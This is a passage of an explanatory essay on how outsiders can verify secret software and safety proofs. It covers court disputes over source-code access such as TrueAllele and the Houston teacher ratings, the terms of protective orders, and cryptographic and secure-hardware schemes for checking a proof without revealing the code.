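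| Penalty for a breach | Automatic payment of $1 million | The same, even for negligence, with $3 million of insurance | Civil and criminal penalties for deliberate breaches |

The program had about 170,000 lines. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, estimated that reading them at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. He used this to argue that inspection was pointless, but the judges took it as proof that an expert could not do the job by looking at a screen and writing notes by hand.

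Nathaniel Adams, whom Pickett's lawyers had also hired, said he needed to compile and run the program. He also wanted to consult biologists and statisticians, which the ban on email would have made difficult. He doubted that any expert would accept automatic liability for a breach.

In a reasonable reply, the State pointed to 36 validation studies of TrueAllele and to professional guidelines that required testing but not source code review. It also said that testers, not code reviewers, had first detected the errors in STRmix, a competing program. The judges accepted this last point, but elsewhere in their opinion they credited source code reviews with detecting the errors. Two weeks later, STRmix (2021) complained that several briefs in the case had misdescribed its software.

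The validation studies did not persuade the judges. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six. Upturn, an advocacy group that submitted a brief, said all the studies predated the version of the program used in Pickett's case.

The judges' best argument was that a DNA mixture has no true likelihood ratio to compare with the program's answer, whereas testers can check a breath tester with a solution of known strength. Testing can show that the program usually separates contributors from strangers, but it is much worse at ruling out that a ratio of a million should have been ten thousand.

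Eighteen courts had already refused to let defendants inspect TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey judges noted that none of those courts had considered whether the code correctly implemented its method, and that many had relied on Perlin's testimony and on one another's rulings. Like Wexler, the judges did not think trade secrecy justified keeping evidence from a defendant.

The appeals court ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code under a protective order, along with design documents, test records, bug reports and change logs. It left the exact terms to the trial judge but criticised the automatic $1 million payment and the restriction to handwritten notes. The decision is useful evidence about access terms, but not about whether TrueAllele contains serious errors.

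### Houston's teacher ratings

In Houston, an expert had access to secret code and still could not reproduce its results. From 2011 the city's school district rated teachers partly on their students' test scores, using software from the company SAS. A teacher could lose their job over a low rating. SAS kept the code secret even from the district, which did not check the scores it received.

The teachers' union sued, and its expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could. He still could not replicate the scores, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers vs. Houston Independent School District* (2017). He said nobody could verify them without SAS's equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions.

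A teacher would also have needed a great deal of data, because the software compared each teacher's students with others across the state, and a correction to one teacher's score could change everyone else's. Small errors mattered because the ratings had sharp boundaries. An index of −2.01 put a teacher in the lowest category, but an index of −1.99 did not.

The judge separated two questions that an auditor of a safety proof would recognise: whether SAS had calculated the score correctly by its own method, and whether that method measured good teaching. He ruled that the first could go to trial, because teachers had no meaningful way to detect a mistake that might make them lose their jobs. He dismissed the claim that the method was irrational, because the Constitution allows governments to use even a "blunt" tool.

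He also saw no need to make SAS publish its secrets. If a public body cannot treat people fairly while relying on a secret algorithm, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy and keep the algorithm secret. This pressures the customer to buy software that can be audited, though it would not help anyone audit SAS's software.

The district settled that October (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). It agreed to restrict its use of such scores and pay $237,000 towards the union's legal costs, according to AFT, the national teachers' union.

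### Time, tools and freedom to report

More time clearly helped Barr's team, but they also needed the right files. NASA had four times as many engineers but lacked the monitor chip's code. In New Jersey, both firms had the Alcotest's source code and still failed to recognise the fuel-cell adjustment. Talking to the programmer might have helped them avoid this mistake. Adelard's assessors could talk to Moore Industries' developers, but a lawsuit makes such conversations harder to arrange.

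Experts need to run the software because reading it often produces only a suspicion. An expert may notice that a program drops some of its data, but has to run it on real cases to find out how much the answer changes. Barr's theory about Task X would have been less convincing if nobody had stopped the task in a real car. The Houston expert's failure shows that experts also need the code's data and settings, as does anyone replaying a safety proof.

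Experts must also be free to report what they find. In these cases they could tell the court, but the public often learned much less. NHTSA released NASA's Toyota report with passages blacked out. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a firm that had criticised Toyota, complained that the regulator had made it extremely difficult for outside experts to work out how NASA reached its conclusions. Barr's full report also stayed confidential, so most of what outsiders know about his findings comes from his testimony.

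An owner can also use the access terms against an expert who has already seen the code. During the Houston case, SAS claimed that the teachers' side had violated its protective order. The court rejected the claim, according to one of the plaintiffs' experts, whose account was republished in *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (Ravitch, 2017). Under a private contract, the expert might have had to fight that accusation in a separate lawsuit.

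The findings in New York became public after the news organisation ProPublica asked Judge Caproni to lift the protective order on FST, arguing that the public had an interest in the code. She agreed in October 2017. SOFREP's *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence* reports that ProPublica published the code online. Two expert statements also became available without redactions. Until then, Nathaniel Adams could explain the problem to the lawyers in Johnson's case, but not to the thousands of other people whose cases had involved FST.

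## Would an ordinary source-code protective order let an expert check a proof?

American courts that hear many software cases have standard protective orders that set access terms, and lawyers adapt them to each dispute. According to WIPO's *An International Guide to Patent Case Management for Judges*, such orders must balance giving lawyers the information they need to argue the case against keeping it from the public and from anyone who makes competitive decisions for the other side.

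The standard terms suit an expert who reads a program to see whether it uses a patented invention. But someone checking a safety proof must run the proof checker, search the files, list the axioms, and see what depends on an assumption by changing it and rebuilding.

### The usual clauses

The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Default Standard for Access to Source Code* applies when the parties cannot agree on terms. The owner puts one copy of the code on a stand-alone computer with a password. An independent escrow agent, whose costs both sides share, keeps the computer. Nobody from the owner's side may use it again until discovery ends, so the owner can't look through the expert's searches.

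Two outside lawyers and two experts may use the computer after the owner has had a chance to object to them. They may not print or copy code unless the owner agrees or the court orders it. The owner must also supply a list of every file with its MD5 checksum, a kind of hash, which helps the expert notice if a file changes.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's model *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents* includes optional clauses on source code. Under these clauses, experts inspect the code on a computer without internet access in a secured room, usually at the office of the owner's lawyers. The owner may watch the experts, but only to prevent them from copying or transmitting code. The experts may request paper copies of limited portions for court documents, but not to read the code elsewhere. They must keep those copies locked away and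 record who has inspected the code.

Before seeing the code, each expert must also give the owner a CV and the names of everyone who has paid for their work in the field over the past five years. The owner then has 14 days to object and, if the dispute reaches the judge, must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the need for that expert.

Another optional clause bars anyone who has seen the code from helping to write patents on the same subject until two years after the case ends. Otherwise they could draft a patent to fit a rival's product. Under the model, some experts may also have to avoid certain other work until the case is over. Courts do not accept every such bar. Schulman's book outline *Source Code & Software Patents* lists a 2011 Colorado case in which the court refused to keep an expert out of the field for four years.

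Some newer orders allow remote review. In *ClearDoc, Inc. d/b/a OpenReel v. RiversideFM, Inc*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, the companies proposed remote review because of the pandemic. The code stays on a virtual machine, and the expert views it through a computer that checks their face and blocks screenshots and the clipboard. The virtual machine contains whatever tools the expert's side specified.

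### The owners' reasons and the examiners' complaints

In *Johnson et al v. Ford Motor Company*, a sudden-acceleration case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, Ford explained its worries in unusual detail. It said outsiders, including suppliers, had only ever seen its throttle code at a Ford site, on a Ford computer operated by a Ford employee. It feared that an expert who could edit the code might change it without leaving a trace, and that a wrongdoer could use the same access to make a counterfeit throttle system. The judge shared Ford's doubts about a remote connection and in 2015 told the parties to plan for a secure room.

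Strict terms can also help the side that wants access. The law firm Nixon Peabody's *Managing source code discovery in patent and high tech intellectual property litigation* (2025) describes how the American chip maker Micron, citing an earlier theft of its technology, tried to avoid giving 73 printed pages of code to lawyers for a Chinese state-owned competitor. The appeals court refused to block the disclosure because the protective order already kept the code from the competitor itself, and Micron could only speculate that the lawyers would break the order.

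The experts who work under these orders are less impressed. In *Source Code Protective Orders, From the Perspective of a Source Code Examiner*, Schulman draws on about twenty years of inspections. He accepts that owners should keep their code from rival engineers, and that an expert with internet access could leak a secret by pasting a function name into a search engine. But he thinks an ordinary confidentiality agreement would often be enough, and he suspects some lawyers want strict terms mainly to make inspection slow and expensive.

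His best example is a copyright case in which experts must compare two programs, but the order keeps the programs on separate computers in different cities and forbids copying between them. He also points out that owners usually review printouts before handing them over, so the owners learn early what the other side has found.

Schulman cites an earlier article, Loren and Johnson-Laird's *Computer Software-Related Litigation* (2012), which discusses handwritten notes, supervisors in the room and a ban on studying printed code elsewhere. Loren and Johnson-Laird call such an order "overly-protective" in their subtitle.

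Bob Zeidman, another expert witness, makes a similar complaint in IPWatchdog's *Outdated Protective Orders are Impeding Software Code Analysis* (2026). He uses a tool that searches the internet to check whether matching code in two programs came from a public source. In one case, the other side accepted many other tools that could connect to the internet and objected only to his comparison tool, even though the computer was offline.

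These critics earn their living from inspections, so they have an interest in making them easier. Zeidman's complaint also matters less for a proof, because a proof checker can work offline if the libraries it needs are already loaded. Schulman's complaints about tools and notes matter much more.

### Why a proof needs less human reading

In the Ford case, the plaintiffs' expert, Nigel Jones, testified that a skilled engineer can read and understand only 100 lines of code a day. He was arguing for better tools, so he had a reason to choose a low figure. However, his figure is close to the ten lines an hour that TrueAllele's co-founder used to argue that inspection was pointless. At Jones's rate, one person would need 3,300 working days, or about 13 years, to read the 330,000 lines of Amazon's Nitro proof.

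A proof checker can go through the whole proof, so the expert does not have to follow the argument. Checking the Nitro proof took half an hour at an earlier stage. The checker should reject the proof of any false lemma, and a clumsy but true lemma does not affect the result. Ordinary source code has no equivalent shortcut, because a compiler will accept a program that does the wrong thing.

People still have to read whatever gives the final theorem its meaning. For the train, that means the sentence about the doors, the four assumptions, and the definitions of "speed" and "locked". If the developer has defined "locked" to mean that the controller has sent the command to lock, the checker will accept a correct proof about that definition. An expert who reads only the theorem would miss that it holds even on a train whose lock has jammed.

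In a large proof, this can still be a lot of reading. If a third of those 330,000 lines were definitions, assumptions and theorem statements, one person reading at Jones's rate would need 1,100 days, or more than four working years. The expert can reduce the reading by choosing one important theorem and using software to trace the definitions it depends on.

An AI model could help, even without an internet connection. The code reviewer Peter Fry, commenting on Zeidman's article, said that capable coding models can now run on a local machine. A model might pick out a suspicious definition of "locked", but someone who knows trains would have to decide whether it mattered.

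### The four tasks under three sets of terms

| Task | Delaware default standard | Northern California model order | *ClearDoc* remote terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the proof checker | Arguable: the owner must supply tools to analyse the code, but the required functions do not include proof checking | Only if the parties add it | Yes, if the expert's side specifies it |
| Search the files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
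| List the axioms and take the list away | Needs the checker, then the owner's consent or a court order | Needs the checker; no electronic copies of source code | The checker can list them, but notes should avoid the contents of the code |
| Change an assumption and rebuild | Build tools only if the court decides that missing files are a problem; no clause on editing | No clause on build tools or editing | The expert can specify build tools; no clause on editing |

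The expert first has to make sure the proof is on the computer. The Delaware standard covers "source code or executable code", and an owner could argue that a proof script is neither. The Northern California definition is broader and includes formulas and engineering specifications that describe a program's algorithms in detail.

The disadvantage of that broader definition is that it lets the owner put the specification, and perhaps the list of assumptions, in the same locked room as the code, although the case for keeping the assumptions secret is much weaker. The expert's side can challenge this, and the owner must then persuade the judge that the material deserves that protection.

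Owners may also want to hand over as little as possible. Nixon Peabody advises them to limit disclosure to the relevant modules and, where appropriate, to redact the rest. An expert can read an ordinary program with some files missing, but a proof checker may stop at the first missing file because later results depend on earlier ones. A partial proof can therefore be almost useless for a replay, even if it contains everything a lawyer would call relevant.

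### Running the checker

In the Ford case, the plaintiffs asked for about fifty tools, and Ford agreed to six tools or types of tool. The judge allowed every tool on the list that could work without editing the source code, as well as a compiler. For any new tool, the plaintiffs had to give ten business days' notice, and Ford then had five days to object. The judge quoted NASA's advice from the Toyota investigation that different analysis tools find remarkably different problems. The same reasoning would support a request to replay a proof in a second checker.

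Most of the tools also had to create files on the computer, and the judge's order allowed this as long as nobody changed Ford's code. A proof checker needs the same permission to save its results, and that permission also lets the expert write small test files. One might contain an obviously false claim, to see whether the checker rejects it. Another might try to prove that the developer's assumptions contradict each other.

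The experts should choose the proof checker themselves, or at least compare its hash with that of the public version. Otherwise the owner supplies both the proof and the program that checks it. MD5 is a poor choice for this comparison because researchers showed in 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash.

The computer also has to be powerful enough to check the proof. The *ClearDoc* terms for visitors to the secure room specify the screen resolution and a comfortable temperature, but not the memory or processor. Office hours could also be too short. The main text of Flyspeck took about six hours to replay, so an expert who started after lunch would need permission to leave the computer running overnight.

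Delaware allows only two experts, but an audit may need three: one who knows the proof checker, one who understands the product and one who can compare the model with the processor. The Northern California model order doesn't limit the number of experts, but it excludes anyone who has ever worked for a party or a party's competitor. This could rule out much of the field, because large technology companies employ many verification specialists.

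### Taking the results out of the room

In Lean, an expert can usually find unfinished proofs by searching for the word "sorry", and the tools that Delaware requires are enough for that. A text search does not show which theorems rely on those unfinished proofs, but a Lean command can list every axiom behind a theorem and show whether it depends on a "sorry". The command takes seconds, but the expert may not be allowed to keep the list.

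In *VideoShare, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2022), VideoShare's expert spent five days inspecting Meta's source code, which ran to more than 2.6 million files. He picked out about 600 and used a script to save their names and locations in a text file on the review computer. VideoShare said the text file contained no source code, but the judge ruled that the expert had violated the protective order. The judge let VideoShare return once to copy the list by hand or make print requests, after which Meta could destroy the file.

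Copying axioms by hand is as tedious as copying file names, and it is also risky, because a small slip such as swapping "for every" and "there is" can change what an axiom means. Schulman reports that in a case between Apple and Samsung, the court stopped Apple from taking printouts of a file comparison because they included lines of source code. A court might stop an expert from taking a printed list of axioms for the same reason.

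Other judges have been more practical. In *Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft zur Forderung der angewandten Forschung e.V. v. Sirius XM Radio Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, 2017), experts could type notes on the review computer and ask for printouts. They had to sign a log and give seven days' notice of who would attend, neither of which would hinder an expert checking a proof.

The same order limited printed code to 500 pages unless the owner agreed to more. At an assumed 50 lines a page, a 330,000-line proof would fill 6,600 pages, so an expert could print about 7.6% of it. The 1,500-page limit in the Micron case would allow about 23%, and the *ClearDoc* terms, which start at 125 pages, would allow less than 2%.

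These percentages overstate the problem, because the expert can read everything on the screen and nobody needs a printed copy of steps that the checker has already tested. Print limits matter more for specialists who can't travel to the room. If definitions, assumptions and theorem statements made up a third of the proof, they would fill 2,200 pages, more than any of these limits allows. The expert would have to choose which ones to send to a rail engineer or a processor designer. The Micron order also allowed no more than 30 consecutive pages, or 1,500 lines, which could prevent a long specification from being printed whole.

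### Changing an assumption

Suppose the expert wants to know whether the train would be safe with a sensor that takes a reading every 0.2 seconds. They change 0.1 to 0.2 in the list of assumptions and rerun the checker. If the proof script can redo the arithmetic automatically, the proof still succeeds. With 0.5 seconds, the proof fails, and the checker shows which step no longer works.

The Ford order would not allow this, because the judge banned any change to the source code. She accepted that an altered program would no longer represent the one in the cars. Ford's expert, John Kelly, also warned that the changes would be very hard to track. He said the plaintiffs could test for faults by applying voltages to the real hardware instead.

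Those arguments are much weaker for a proof. An expert changes an assumption to learn how much the original proof depends on it, which can't be tested on hardware. The expert isn't claiming that the altered proof describes the product. The same is true of a sabotage test, in which the expert deliberately introduces errors. Kelly saw no benefit in doing this, but Fonseca and colleagues used it to confirm the gap in IronFleet's specification.

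Kelly's worry about keeping track of changes is reasonable, but the expert could address it by working on a second copy on the same computer and using hashes to show that the original had not changed. The ban on copying may rule this out unless the order makes an exception. The Ford judge left some room for a later request, because she thought it premature to allow editing before the experts had read the code.

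The developer can sometimes make editing unnecessary by writing the proof to cover a range of values. If the door proof covers any train whose acceleration multiplied by the sensor interval is no more than 1 km/h, the expert can use a sensor interval of 0.2 seconds without editing the original files. This does not help with a sabotage test.

The expert may also be unable to rebuild the program, because Delaware's standard requires the owner to supply compilers and build scripts only if the court decides that missing files are a problem. The expert needs these tools to link the source code to the binary, even when no files are missing. Delaware's list of checksums helps a little because it covers executable files. If the expert can extract the program installed in the product, they can compare its checksum with the listed one. A match would show that the installed program is the same as the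 one on the review computer, but the expert can link that program to the source code only by rebuilding it.

Even an expert who manages to check the proof cannot publish the result freely. The Northern California order limits use of the protected material to the lawsuit, and it covers summaries as well as copies. Schulman also warns that when the owner's lawyers question the expert before trial, they may point out that the expert worked under restrictions while their own expert saw everything. That attack would be weaker against a successful replay of the proof, which either side can repeat, than against the expert's opinion that "locked" has the wrong definition.

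## Can a proof be checked without anyone outside reading the code?

Courts restrict what experts may do in a source-code room because people remember what they read. But a program can do most of the checking of a proof, so a developer could let a machine check the secret files and give outsiders only the result. The outsiders would need good reason to believe that the machine had checked the right files, and the developer that nothing else had leaked.

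Suppose the manufacturer of a train's door controller keeps its code and proof secret, and a rail operator wants to check them before buying. The two companies could attempt this in three main ways. They can share control of a sealed computer that runs the checker, the manufacturer can publish a cryptographic proof about the hidden files, or the checker can run on a processor that reports to outsiders which program it is running.

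### A sealed server

*Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries*, by Chaki, Schallhart and Veith, describes a protocol they first presented in 2007. They had in mind companies that buy Windows device drivers or car software and receive the compiled program without its source code. They named it after the amanat, a noble prisoner whom one side of a contract held hostage. Their amanat is a server that works for the customer at the supplier's site. The supplier inspects every message the server sends, and the server never goes back to the customer.

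The protocol has to meet two requirements, conformance and secrecy. Conformance means the customer can confirm that the program they bought came from the source code that passed the check. Secrecy means the customer learns nothing about the source code beyond what the compiled program and the verdict already reveal.

For the doors, slightly simplified, it would work like this:

1. The operator creates a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. The server holds the private key, and the manufacturer gets only the public one. All the server's connections run through a filter that the manufacturer controls.
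2. The two companies agree on a compiler and a proof checker. The operator signs both, and the server refuses any tool without a valid signature.
3. Before it receives any code, the server generates a list of random numbers, encrypts each one separately and sends the encrypted list to the manufacturer.
4. The manufacturer sends in the source code and the proof. The server runs the checker and compiles the code. It writes a detailed report for the manufacturer and a short verdict for the operator, then signs the verdict and the compiled program together, using the next random number on its list.
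5. The server gives the manufacturer these results and the key to that one random number. The manufacturer repeats the compilation and the check on its own machines, confirms that the results match and makes sure that the server used the right number. If it is happy with the verdict, it forwards the program, the verdict and the signature.
6. The operator checks the signature.

The server has to fix its random numbers before it sees the code so that it can't use them to leak information about the code. This kind of signature includes a random number, and a dishonest server that chose it after reading the files could pick an even number if the controller filters its speed readings and an odd one if it doesn't. The operator could then read that fact from an ordinary-looking signature, and a long number could reveal far more. The server encrypts its list of numbers because a manufacturer that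 knew them in advance might be able to forge signatures.

Chaki and colleagues prove that secrecy holds unconditionally, so even a customer with unlimited computing power could learn nothing from the signature. However, their definition of secrecy does not count what the compiled program reveals, and a determined customer can learn a lot by reverse-engineering it.

The conformance guarantee is weaker. It holds in all but a negligible fraction of cases if the encryption and signatures are secure and the supplier has only realistic computing power. It also requires that the supplier cannot extract the private key from the server, which depends on physical security.

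A third party can host the server. The host needs no knowledge of verification, but both companies have to trust its security, and the supplier has to let an encrypted copy of its code leave the building. Alternatively, the server can stay at the supplier's site in a sealed room or box that the customer or someone else inspects. Chaki and colleagues think this is practical because a supplier has no business reason to break a seal that someone will check before the product goes into use. That is true only if the inspectors would notice a skilled break-in, because a supplier that copied the signing key without leaving a trace could sign any verdict it liked.

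The protocol's great strength is that it links the source code to the binary. The server compiles the code itself, so the operator can copy the program from a controller in a carriage and compare it with the signed one. But the compiler must produce identical output every time, or the manufacturer's check in step 5 will fail, as it would have for Huawei's inconsistent builds.

The signature shows only that the program and the verdict came from the same source. If the doors later fail and a court asks for the code, the manufacturer could still hand over a version with no comments and with random letters in place of every name, as long as it compiled to the same program and got the same verdict. Chaki and colleagues suggest including a hash of the source code in the verdict, so that only the original files will match.

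Chaki and colleagues list other tools the server can run, including static analysers, measurements of test coverage and comparisons between two versions of a program. An auditor could use the server to count skipped steps, list the axioms or even run sabotage tests, if the supplier agreed to release the results.

The supplier can also hold back a bad verdict, correct the code and try again without telling the customer. Earlier failures don't make a valid proof less valid, but repeated attempts are a problem for tests that involve chance. Chaki and colleagues propose that such tools take their random seed from the supplier's files, but the supplier could then try different seeds until its product passed.

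### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Chaki and colleagues judged this approach impractical for most verification tools of the time because the tools, except for theorem provers, did not produce detailed enough proofs. The cryptography has since improved. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, report that some newer schemes produce proofs of a few kilobytes that take milliseconds to check.

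The supplier first puts a description of its system and a random number through a public formula and publishes the result, called a commitment. Nobody can work out the description from the commitment, and the supplier can't find a different description that gives the same result. If a court later orders the supplier to reveal the description and the random number, anyone can repeat the calculation and check whether the result matches the commitment.

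The supplier also needs a certificate, which is evidence that makes it quick to check that the system is correct. For the doors, the certificate could be the controller's invariant that if the doors are unlocked, the latest reading was zero.

Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, combine commitments and certificates. Model checking is a way to establish that every possible run of a system meets a specification. In their method, the specification φ and the certificate v are public and the system M is secret. The supplier proves that it knows a system M and a random number r that meet two conditions:

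- v is a valid certificate that M satisfies φ
- Com(M; r) = c, where Com is the public formula and c is the published commitment.

The certificate is a ranking function, which gives each state of the system a non-negative whole number or infinity. The researchers pair the system with a small automaton that follows each run and marks certain steps. A run breaks the specification only if it contains infinitely many marked steps. The ranking function's value must be finite at the start, never rise, and fall at every marked step. Since a non-negative whole number can't keep falling forever, no run can break the specification. In one example, a computer requests a connection, waits for a reply and retries a limited number of times. The ranking function shows that it can't wait forever.

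The door property is simpler because it only says that something must never happen. The ranking function can give zero to every permitted state and infinity to every forbidden one. The supplier must then show that the train starts in a permitted state, that no step leads from a permitted state to a forbidden one, and that the doors are never unlocked above 1 km/h in a permitted state. The last condition needs no secrecy, because anyone can check it from the certificate.

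### Two ways to hide the system

Berrang and colleagues offer two schemes. In the explicit scheme, both sides use the public information to list every step that would break the certificate, such as going from "unlocked, latest reading 0" to "unlocked, latest reading 5 km/h". The supplier then proves that the secret controller never takes a step on the list.

The supplier can use a polynomial to prove that the controller takes no step on the list of violations, without revealing which steps it does take. Suppose the conceivable steps are 1, 2 and 3. The controller takes step 1, and steps 2 and 3 are violations. The supplier needs a polynomial that equals 1 at x = 1 and 0 at the other two points, such as (x − 2)(x − 3)/2. It commits to this polynomial and proves, without revealing it, that its value is zero at 2 and 3. A polynomial is zero at both points exactly when (x − 2)(x − 3) divides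 it, so the supplier only has to prove that the division leaves no remainder. The proof is just as short for three million steps as for three.

The scheme also needs a trusted setup, in which someone creates public parameters from a secret number and then destroys the number. Anyone who kept it could forge proofs. Berrang and colleagues assume the people involved carry out the setup honestly, for instance by sharing the job among several parties.

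The explicit scheme soon becomes too slow as systems grow. A system with 4,096 (2^12) states, which has almost 17 million pairs of states to consider, is about the largest it could handle within two hours on a machine with 32 virtual processors. In the largest example it completed, listing the violations took most of the time.

The symbolic scheme avoids the list by describing the system with rules about whole-number variables, written as linear inequalities. Suppose one of the controller's secret rules leaves the doors unlocked only if r ≤ 0, where r is the latest reading. A violation would require the doors to be unlocked when 1 ≤ r. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling r gives 1 ≤ 0, which is impossible, so this rule can't cause a violation.

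By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply them by suitable non-negative numbers and add them up to reach a contradiction. The supplier proves that it knows the right multipliers, without revealing them or its own rules. The lemma applies to fractions as well as whole numbers, but the scheme needs whole-number multipliers of limited size, so it will sometimes fail to certify a correct system. The probability that it will certify an incorrect one is negligible.

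This scheme handled about two million (2^21) states in a model of a computer requesting a network address. The proof took 25 minutes to produce and three minutes to check. A version of the same model with a hundredth as many states took just as long, because the work depends on the number of rules and conditions, not the number of states. A scheduler for five processes had only about 1,200 states but led to 38,427 conditions, and the machine ran out of memory.

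The door controller would fit either scheme. A model with speeds up to 2 km/h in steps of 0.1 km/h has 21 possible speeds, 21 possible readings and two positions for the lock, which makes 882 states. Software that calculates braking distances would be harder to fit, because the distance grows with the square of the speed and the symbolic scheme accepts only linear rules. All the published examples are models of protocols and schedulers, so they are poor evidence that the method could handle a program like the Nitro Isolation Engine.

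### What the public part reveals and hides

Berrang and colleagues warn that the specification or the certificate can itself reveal the system. In the extreme case, only one system fits them, and anyone who can check the proof could reconstruct it. They leave it to the user to choose a specification and certificate that avoid this, and describe finding a systematic way to do so as an open problem.

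The door example suggests that this will be a common difficulty. Its certificate separates permitted states from forbidden ones, so it is the controller's invariant. With this method, the manufacturer would have to publish its invariant to keep its code secret. That would do little harm to the door manufacturer, but it could seriously harm the maker of a hypervisor.

The public part can also contain too little. A model of the doors has to describe the train as well as the controller, so it must include the 0.1-second interval between readings and the acceleration limit. If the manufacturer puts these in the hidden model, the operator sees a proof that the doors are locked above 1 km/h but can't tell that it depends on the sensor. The operator should insist on a public specification that begins "if a reading arrives every 0.1 seconds and the train accelerates at no more than 1 m/s²".

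A supplier could commit to a hidden system that has no steps, and it would pass every check in the explicit scheme because it never takes a forbidden step. The operator therefore needs separate evidence that the committed system is the one in the train.

The weakest part of the method is the link between the model and the compiled program. The commitment stops the supplier from switching to a different model later, but it doesn't show that the model matches the program. The prototype's models are written in a simple, purpose-built language and can differ from the real code. To rule out a mismatch, someone would have to open the commitment and compare the two, or the supplier would need a further zero-knowledge proof that the installed program behaves like the model.

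Scaramuzza and colleagues mention Volkswagen's diesel engines, whose software detected laboratory tests and changed how the engine ran. A valid safety proof covers every input, so it would expose such a trick if the trick broke the proved property. But a company prepared to cheat could commit to a model that has the property and install a different one.

### Earlier zero-knowledge schemes

Other researchers had already developed zero-knowledge versions of several kinds of logical proof. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), ZKUNSAT, published in 2022, was the first practical zero-knowledge scheme for showing that a logical formula has no solution. Engineers can write a question such as "can the doors be unlocked at 2 km/h within the first ten readings?" as a formula. If the formula has no solution, the answer is no.

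ZKUNSAT's evidence that a formula has no solution is a series of small deductions ending in a contradiction. For example, "A or B" and "not A or C" together imply "B or C". *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (2025) explains that ZKUNSAT turns each statement into a polynomial and checks that the polynomials at every step fit together. The outsider learns the length of the proof and the size of its largest statement. The supplier's computer needs a lot of memory, which limits the size of the problem.

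It is less clear how much ZKUNSAT hides. Berrang and colleagues say that ZKUNSAT and similar schemes prove public statements and keep only the proof secret, but *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* describes the formula as private. If the formula can be private, a developer could build it from secret code, but would still need a cryptographic commitment to show which program it came from.

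Two later schemes cover richer kinds of logic. ZKSMT handles formulas that can include arithmetic, and zkPi handles theorems in Lean. As Berrang and colleagues describe it, zkPi would let the door manufacturer publish its theorem and hide the proof script. However, a theorem about the controller's code must include or refer to that code, so zkPi alone would not keep the code secret. In 2021, Fang, Darais and colleagues developed a zero-knowledge scheme for static analysis that lets a developer prove what an analysis would find in a secret program.

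A more general approach is to prove in zero knowledge that a program ran and produced a particular output. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) gives a typical statement: "I executed this program on this input and obtained this output." If the program is a proof checker and the input is the secret code with its proof, the operator learns only that the checker accepted them. The developer has to express the checker's calculation as a fixed network of additions and multiplications. Engineers traditionally built a new network by hand for each application and often made mistakes. A mistake could let a false statement pass verification, so the network becomes part of the trusted computing base.

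### Secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's administrator should not be able to read. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the program running there, a process called attestation, and an outsider can check the statement from anywhere. A processor with both features could replace the amanat's sealed box. The manufacturer would send its code and proof into the protected area in encrypted form, the checker would run there, and only the verdict would come out. The operator would then rely on the chip's maker instead of the people who inspect the seal.

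*Agora* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a service that checks compiled programs on hardware of this kind. An outside tool first analyses the compiled program and produces statements about what is true after each instruction. Nobody has to trust this tool, because a small program in the protected area checks those statements against what the instructions do. It then works out which conditions the compiled program must meet to satisfy a chosen safety policy.

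Agora sends those conditions to outsiders, who earn a bounty if they find a flaw. It does not rely on an automatic solver to test them, because even widely used solvers have had serious bugs. It records the results, along with the program that passed, on a blockchain (a public record that is very hard to alter). Agora needed 72% less trusted code than an earlier tool for one of its policies, which makes sure that a piece of code stays within its own area of memory.

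The bounty hunters' files describe what the program does, so a company with secret code could not use this part of Agora. It wouldn't need to if it already had a safety proof, since the protected area could run a proof checker. A valid proof would also be stronger evidence than an unclaimed bounty, because Chen and colleagues have to assume that enough honest bounty hunters take part and can find the bugs.

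The hardware has known weaknesses. Agora's design does not deal with side-channel attacks, which work out a secret from clues such as how long a calculation takes. Its second policy checks for defences against load value injection, an attack that exploits a processor flaw to feed false data into a protected calculation. In 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses a cheap device attached to a server's memory to steal secret keys from recent processors, including a key that Intel machines use for attestation.

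That attack requires physical access to the machine. If the manufacturer hosts the machine, it might be able to fake a verdict with a stolen key. The manufacturer has to worry about its code being exposed if the operator is the host. The safest host may be a third party that neither company controls, as in one of the two arrangements for the amanat.

Attestation identifies the checker, not the program in the train, so the signed verdict must also include a hash of the compiled controller, which the operator can compare with the hash of the program in the train. If the protected area checks a proof about source code, it should compile the code too, as the amanat does. A checker that examines the compiled program directly, like Agora's, doesn't require trust in a compiler. If the controller had a secure processor, it could report the hash of its own program while the train was in service.

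### Back to the speed sensor

The manufacturer could use any of these methods correctly and then fit the cheaper sensor, which is too slow to meet the proof's 0.1-second assumption. The amanat's signature would still be valid, the zero-knowledge proof would still pass, and the secure processor would still confirm that the checker accepted the safety proof. None of these methods checks the sensor, so the operator has to measure it and needs to know what the proof assumes about it.

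The operator needs to agree on what the verdict will contain before anyone runs the checker. Chaki and colleagues already let the amanat report the specification with the result. The operator should also ask for the assumptions and definitions. In a large proof, the definitions could reveal much of the design. But if the manufacturer keeps them secret, the operator gets a reliable verdict on a statement it can't fully understand.

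This is less of a problem if the specification is already public. Chaki and colleagues point out that Microsoft's tool for checking Windows device drivers has built-in specifications, because all drivers use the same well-defined interface. A supplier can check its secret driver with such a tool without writing its own specification. The same could work for cryptographic software that must follow a published standard. A door controller with an unusual definition of "locked" would still need a human reader.

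## When is access for the regulator alone enough?

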